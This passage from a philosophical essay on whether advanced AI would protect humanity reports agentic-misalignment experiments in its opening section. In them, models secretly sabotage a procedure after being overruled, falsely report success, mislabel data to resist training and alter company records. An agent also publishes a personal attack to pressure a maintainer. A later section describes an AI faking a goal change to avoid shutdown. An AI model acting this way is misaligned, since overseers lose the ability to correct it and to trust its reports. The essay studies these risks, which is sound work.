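In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional AI project. The team planned to remove a model's internal representations of its own thoughts. Gemini objected that the model would then be unable to say it withdrew its consent. After the project leader overruled it, Gemini secretly replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the procedure changed nothing. Gemini reported that the procedure had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly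 in 11 of those. Several other models also interfered, but almost always told the team.

In another experiment, models had to label records of an AI refusing orders to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress other AIs. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the team warned the models that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. The rate fell to 28% without the warning, and to 17% when the team instead warned that the other label would be used to discourage refusals.

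With the original warning and a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos was wrong only 7% of the time, but it usually failed to give a valid label, mostly because it refused to. With the looser definition and an official option to decline, its error rate was 4%. If these had been answers to a questionnaire about its values, anyone who saw only the first set would have got a very different impression of Mythos.

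These results partly support Heylighen. The models seem to have acted on human ideas about consent, suffering and political freedom, which they could have learned from text. But nobody had given them the goal of protecting AI welfare or dissidents, so the results count against his claim that a model's goals come only from its users. Values learned from text can lead a model to act against its instructions.

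A model that disobeys an order because the order would harm people might also refuse to help kill them. Such disobedience is some evidence that models' acquired values can favour people in practice. But the models also gave weight to other AIs' distress. An AI that cared equally about people and AIs, and could run ten AIs on the electricity that supports one person, might favour the AIs even if it felt no kinship with them.

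A single model's values can also vary from one run to the next. In a third scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company hide a payment to himself, and altered the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it warned the investors, once after the founder had told it to stop taking action. Assigning this model a single V would be hard because its conduct depended so much on the details of the run.

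In a real incident that resembled these tests, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Lynch and colleagues cite this as a warning of what agents can do with broad permissions.

They also warn against using their results to rank models, because they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted some scenarios to particular models. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out misbehavior, since a model that misbehaves 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of behaving well in all twenty. Some models' outputs also mentioned that the scenario might be a test, including Gemini's in 12 of its 20 runs of the first scenario.

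### Choices that cost something

A model gives up nothing by telling a researcher that it would prefer people to survive. K is therefore zero in the comparison between V + S and K, so even a tiny V would be enough to produce that answer. A forced choice between human survival and a large gain for the model's other goals would be more informative, because it could suggest how large V was relative to K. But the choice would still be hypothetical, and the model might act differently if it could really have the gain.

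The simulated companies come closer, because an agent that spares Kyle fails at its task. But it gives up only a small assignment at a fictional firm, and people can switch it off afterwards. An AI that no longer needed people would weigh their survival against everything it could do with the Earth. Researchers could simulate that choice with current models, but a model might spare everyone because it recognised a test or still expected people to correct it.

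The AI that faced the choice would also probably have had much more training. It could strengthen the concern for people that a model absorbed from human writing, as Anthropic seems to have managed with blackmail. But training that mainly rewarded results on long tasks could weaken that concern, or leave it intact but add a goal that the model valued more.

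## An agent that reasons about what is right

Training or selection might give an AI some concern for people, but some philosophers hope that moral reasoning would be a more dependable source. If wiping out humanity would be wrong, a sufficiently intelligent AI might work this out for itself, much as it might prove a theorem, and then act on it regardless of what its makers had trained it to want.

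### Intelligence and final goals

The main obstacle to this hope is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

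Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can have this skill and still want something very odd. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

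David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire supports the thesis. Someone who believes that a charity saves lives will give to it only if they want something that giving would achieve, such as saving lives. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth about morality and still want only paperclips.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, its other desires might be strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Someone might also build a system that pursued a goal very effectively but had nothing in it that we would recognise as a belief or a desire. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts moved everyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack a faculty needed to understand them fully.

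The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely each one is or how easily anyone could build it. If it is true, intelligence can't guarantee that an AI will spare people, but most intelligent AIs might still spare them.

### Why an agent would turn down a new goal

A paperclip maximiser would refuse to start valuing people because it would judge any change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask what you could say to one that was about to turn you into paperclips. You could point out a mistake in its calculations, if it had made one. Otherwise you would have to show that sparing you would eventually lead to more paperclips.

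Miller and colleagues also describe an exception, in which an AI serves its current goal better by changing that goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip maximiser is still weak and has a 10% chance of avoiding being switched off. If it survives, it will make a million paperclips, so it expects to make 100,000. It could rewrite its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and people's wishes. If people can verify the change, its chance of survival rises to 80%. It would then make only 400,000 paperclips if it survived, because it would also use resources for people, but the expected number would rise to 320,000. After the change, it would no longer want to kill everyone, even if it became strong enough to do so.

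This works only if the AI needs other agents to treat it well and they can see at least part of its goal. If it could fake the change, it would keep its 80% chance of surviving to make a million paperclips. It would then expect to make 800,000 on average, so it would have no reason to change. The experiments on language models suggest that people would find it hard to tell a real change from a fake one.

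Miller and colleagues say their exception refutes only a strong version of Bostrom's thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal in every environment. The exception is compatible with a weaker version, that each combination of intelligence and goal can exist in some environment. It wouldn't apply to an AI that was by far the most powerful agent around, because that AI would not need to impress anyone. At the other extreme, an AI competing with thousands of equals might give up nearly all of its original goal for one that made the others treat it well. Neither AI discovers that people matter. The weak paperclip maximiser comes to care about people because they can switch it off, but it would go on caring after they no longer could, unlike an AI that cooperates only while doing so serves its goals.

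Bostrom also gives an example closer to moral reasoning, in which an agent's final goal concerns its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Designers might similarly give an AI the goal of doing whatever is right. Learning more about ethics would then change its plans but not its goal, so it would have no reason to resist learning. But its interest in ethics would come from its designers, and another equally intelligent AI might have no such interest.

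### Four premises

The conclusion that moral reasoning would lead an AI to protect humanity depends on four premises: there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants, the AI discovers them, it is motivated to act on them, and they favour human survival. The table gives an invented probability for each premise, assuming the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Probability that all are true so far |
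|---|---|---|
| There are moral truths | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The AI discovers them | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| It is moved to act on them | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| They favour human survival | 0.8 | 0.18 |

On these figures, each premise is at least as likely as not, but the probability that all of them are true is less than one in five. Even if each premise had a probability of 0.9, the result would be only about 0.66. These figures don't estimate humanity's chance of survival, because an AI could spare people for other reasons. For an AI whose goal is to do whatever is right, the third probability would be close to 1, which would raise the result from the original figures to about 0.36.

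### Finding moral truths and caring about them

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares such truths to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an alien who work correctly on the same theorem will all reach the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are like this, there is "a decent chance" that people and AIs will come to agree about them.

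Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, gives an example of a claim that any reasonable being might accept. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that if two actions involve exactly the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce, there is a reason to choose the one that produces more. He also imagines visiting a planet whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason, and says we would doubt their rationality.

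This is a good case for thinking that at least one claim about value isn't just a matter of taste. But the claim applies only when everything else is equal. A paperclip maximiser that killed people would give up their happiness for something it wanted, so it would be unlike the people on Crisp's planet.

A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at finding moral truths, if there are any, but it might not find them all. Philosophers have argued about ethics for centuries, and Crisp thinks that someone who disagrees with equally good philosophers should suspend judgement. An AI that reasoned far better than we do would have little reason to worry if we disagreed with it, but it might also disagree with other AIs that reason as well as it does.

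The step from knowing what is right to doing it is harder to defend. Sekatskaya points out that a free agent can recognise a moral obligation and still break it, whereas nobody can break a physical law. Most of us have at some time failed to do something we believed we ought to do. Followers of Immanuel Kant are more optimistic about reason. The philosopher Tim Mulgan, in *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), describes them as believing that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more.

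Mulgan suggests that a superintelligence would try to understand the universe, because knowledge is useful for almost any goal. It might discover a God, or a reason the universe exists, and this knowledge might change what it wanted. We can't rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves, but we have no example of a discovery that changes the goals of every mind that makes it.

An AI might also be unsure whether there are moral truths. Chakrabarti (2025), who updated an earlier letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, suggests that an AI might discover a universal morality and be glad it had kept people alive. This possibility gives an AI a reason to spare people for now if it would want to follow such a morality. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want to follow one, so the possibility wouldn't change its plans.

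### Norms that any cooperating agents might share

Agents might also come to share moral rules without discovering any independent truths. Sekatskaya compares this to sharks and dolphins, which separately evolved streamlined bodies because both had to move quickly through water. Any social species probably needs a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. She thinks intelligent agents that have to cooperate might accept such rules for the same reason.

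This is plausible, and doesn't require moral facts to exist. But the rule protects members of the group, and an AI's group might consist only of other AIs. People's long-standing rules against killing one another don't protect cattle. Sekatskaya makes the convergence depend on cooperation continuing to benefit both sides, which is the condition most likely to fail once an AI no longer needs people.

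She then asks why an AI that could rewrite itself wouldn't delete its moral sense and take over. She answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make you stop caring about babies and might make you enjoy killing them. Most people would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and would never be punished, because they care about babies now. Sekatskaya thinks an AI that wholeheartedly identified with its concern for people would refuse too, just as Hinton expects a motherly AI to keep its instincts, though this assumes the AI already has that concern.

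Sekatskaya doubts that an AI will identify with values imposed by threats to retrain or delete it. She would give sufficiently advanced AIs rights, including a right not to be altered without their consent. An AI that keeps its values only under threat will probably drop them when the threat ends. But an agent can also identify with values it didn't choose. People's love of babies comes from natural selection, not choice, yet few regard it as an outside constraint. A right to refuse alteration would also let an AI block the correction of any mistakes in its concern for people.

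### A compassionate AI that wants no more births

An AI could be moved by moral considerations and still conclude that humanity should end. Metzinger (2017), *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, presents a thought experiment about a superintelligence that has no hidden goals and fully respects the values people gave it. It studies conscious creatures and finds that they suffer far more than they realise. It also notices that people consider it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier, and infers that they value reducing suffering above increasing joy. Since nobody can suffer from never having existed, it decides that it would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth never to exist.

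People would reject this conclusion, and the AI would attribute that to what Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on existing, even when it isn't in their interest.

The result depends on how much suffering counts relative to joy. Suppose an average life contains 60 units of joy and 40 of suffering. Its value is 60 − 40 = 20 if the two count equally, but 60 − 80 = −20 if suffering counts twice as much. The value becomes negative once a unit of suffering counts for more than 1.5 units of joy. An AI could therefore agree with us about every fact of human life and still oppose new births because it gives suffering somewhat more weight than we do.

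Metzinger isn't predicting that this will happen. He says the claim about how much creatures suffer may be false, and that a benevolent AI might instead help people change their brains to make their lives better. Anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence, generally don't want to kill anyone, so the AI he describes might try to persuade people to stop having children. Metzinger expects people would go to war with it.

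There is also a reason to doubt the AI's argument. It treats the wish to live as a bias because living often feels bad, which assumes that only feelings matter. Many people think a hard life can be worth living for the sake of their children or their work. If an AI really respected people's values, it would have to count these values too. Chakrabarti's letter sensibly advises an AI in this position to discuss its conclusion at length with a representative group of people and to check its calculations for a sign error.

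Metzinger doesn't believe in independent moral facts, and the AI he imagines doesn't appeal to any. It only tries to make people's own values consistent. The danger he describes could therefore arise even if moral realism were false.

### Whether humanity matters, and why

Mulgan warns that the right values may not be friendly to people. A superintelligence might find a God to whom we are irrelevant, or come to believe that we don't matter and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose.

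He thinks this could make efforts to build a friendly AI backfire. To look after people reliably, an AI would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have pleasant or distressing experiences and goals that can fail. It would then be a rational agent, and if the Kantians are right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. A machine that was good at achieving its goals but lacked this understanding might never discover that we don't matter.

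The figures in the table imply a 22.5% chance that an AI is moved by moral truths. In a fifth of these cases, or 4.5% overall, the truths don't favour human survival. An AI that began by caring nothing for people would therefore have an 18% chance of coming to protect them through moral discovery, while one that would otherwise have protected people would have a 4.5% chance of ceasing to do so. The worse we expect an AI's initial values to be, the more reason we have to hope that it will revise them through moral reasoning.

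Even people who want humanity to survive disagree about why extinction would be bad. Some think it would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. On this view, if everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity's end would not be bad. Others, like Parfit and the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, also count the loss of all the good the future could contain. Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. A third group, including the philosopher David Benatar, thinks it would be better if nobody existed, though most of its members oppose killing people to bring this about.

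An AI that adopted one of these views might behave very differently from an AI that adopted another.

| What the AI believes about extinction | Everyone freely stops having children | The AI kills everyone and creates a larger population of happier minds |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering and early deaths make it bad | Not bad | Very bad |
| The loss of future good also makes it bad | Very bad | Possibly good |
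| It would be better if nobody existed | Good | Bad |

None of these views would lead an AI to protect humanity in every situation. Even among the people who worry most about losing the future, some would count artificial minds as part of that future. An AI that agreed with them might care a great deal about the future without caring whether it included any humans.

### Street's dilemma

If people value humanity's survival because they have discovered that it matters, an AI might make the same discovery. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to doubt that our values came from such discoveries. She begins with judgements that people in most cultures accept, for example that we should help our families, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. Natural selection can explain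 why people accept them, since creatures that regarded kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants.

Street imagines how our values might have differed if we had evolved like other animals. If we were like lions, men might often have felt they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not have held it against them. If we were like social insects, we might have valued our own survival only when it was useful to the community. She accepts that culture and reflection also shape what people value, but thinks they act on tendencies that natural selection produced.

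A moral realist has to explain how these tendencies relate to the moral truth. If they are unrelated, Street says, we are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. It would arrive only by luck. She lists six common judgements, each with an opposite that people could have accepted instead. If selection had nothing to do with the truth, and each judgement were as likely to be false as true, the chance that all six were true would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

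Street argues that careful thought may not correct our values, because we can only test a value against other values, and the same process shaped those too.

A realist can instead claim that selection favoured our ancestors because they could recognise moral truths. Street answers that biologists have a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they should feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this would have happened whether or not the feeling was correct. Similarly, we pull our hands away from hot surfaces because doing so protected our ancestors, and we can explain this reflex without assuming that it detects a fact about what we ought to do.

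Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of the creatures that have them. From our standpoint, it is still true that our children's lives are valuable, and we can still believe this after criticizing it as thoroughly as we can. But a being that started with very different attitudes could reason without mistakes and reach a different conclusion.

### What realists say in reply

Some realists defend the view that selection gave us an ability to track moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can safely accept one side of Street's dilemma whether a particular claim about value is true or false. He concludes that Street has given realists nothing new to worry about.

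The Harvard course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common reply, that Street's argument would prove too much. Selection shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something, just as it shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to act. If this influence means that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, then reasons for belief should depend on them too, which many people find much harder to accept.

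Pain seems to support realism because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street answers that part of being in pain is wanting it to stop. Some patients on certain drugs report that they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it, and it is hard to see why the sensation is then bad for them. Some realists reply that they meant only that value is independent of our beliefs about value, not of feelings like these. Whichever side is right, an AI could agree that a person's pain is bad for that person and have no wish to prevent it.

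The reply that matters most for AI is de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). It draws on Sidgwick's response to Darwin, who had remarked that if we lived like bees, mothers would think it right to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick thought this might cast doubt on many everyday moral rules, but not on the principle that everyone's good counts equally. As Crisp explains the argument, selection favoured the ability to reason because it helped our ancestors survive, but that ability also lets us understand truths that were no use to them, including this principle. If thought alone can establish the principle, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal.

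If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, an AI with no evolutionary history could reach the same principle as a human philosopher. But Crisp points out that an egoist could defend selfishness in the same way. Selection tends to produce creatures that favour themselves and their relatives, so it doesn't explain belief in pure selfishness any better than belief in pure impartiality. He also doubts that the world's moral traditions have converged on the principle. Most teach duties that depend on people's roles or on returning favours, which are very different from counting everyone equally.

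Guy Kahane argues in *Evolution and impartiality* that the appeal to evolution is self-defeating. If evolution discredits our preference for ourselves and our relatives, it also discredits our belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need. Any successful defence of that belief would also defend the preference. Aubé Beaudoin (2015) objects in *La réponse naturelle* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer still can't explain, except by luck, why so many judgements that helped our ancestors survive are also true.

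Even if these objections fail, the principle might not protect humanity. An impartial AI would count people's happiness, but it would replace them if it could use the same resources to produce more happiness in other minds. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend concern for everyone partly by rejecting special concern for ourselves and the people close to us, and a wish to preserve humanity in particular looks very much like such a special concern.

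### Where a value came from and who will share it

Even if kin selection explains why a father loves his daughter, it leaves open whether his love is justified. The same is true of people's concern for the species, which grew out of older feelings through culture and reflection. If Street is right, this concern depends on our standpoint, but we still have to live from that standpoint.

The explanation, however, removes a reason to expect other minds to agree with us. If people loved their children because they had perceived a fact that any intelligent being could perceive, we could expect an AI to perceive it too. But if they love them because unloving parents left fewer descendants, the widespread agreement among humans reflects their shared ancestry, and is little evidence of what a mind without that ancestry would value. An AI might still learn the same concern from human writing.

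Crisp observes that nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 just because arithmetic was useful to our ancestors. We can also expect any capable AI to agree, because its bridges would fall down if it got its sums wrong. But it could build sound bridges without placing any value on human survival.
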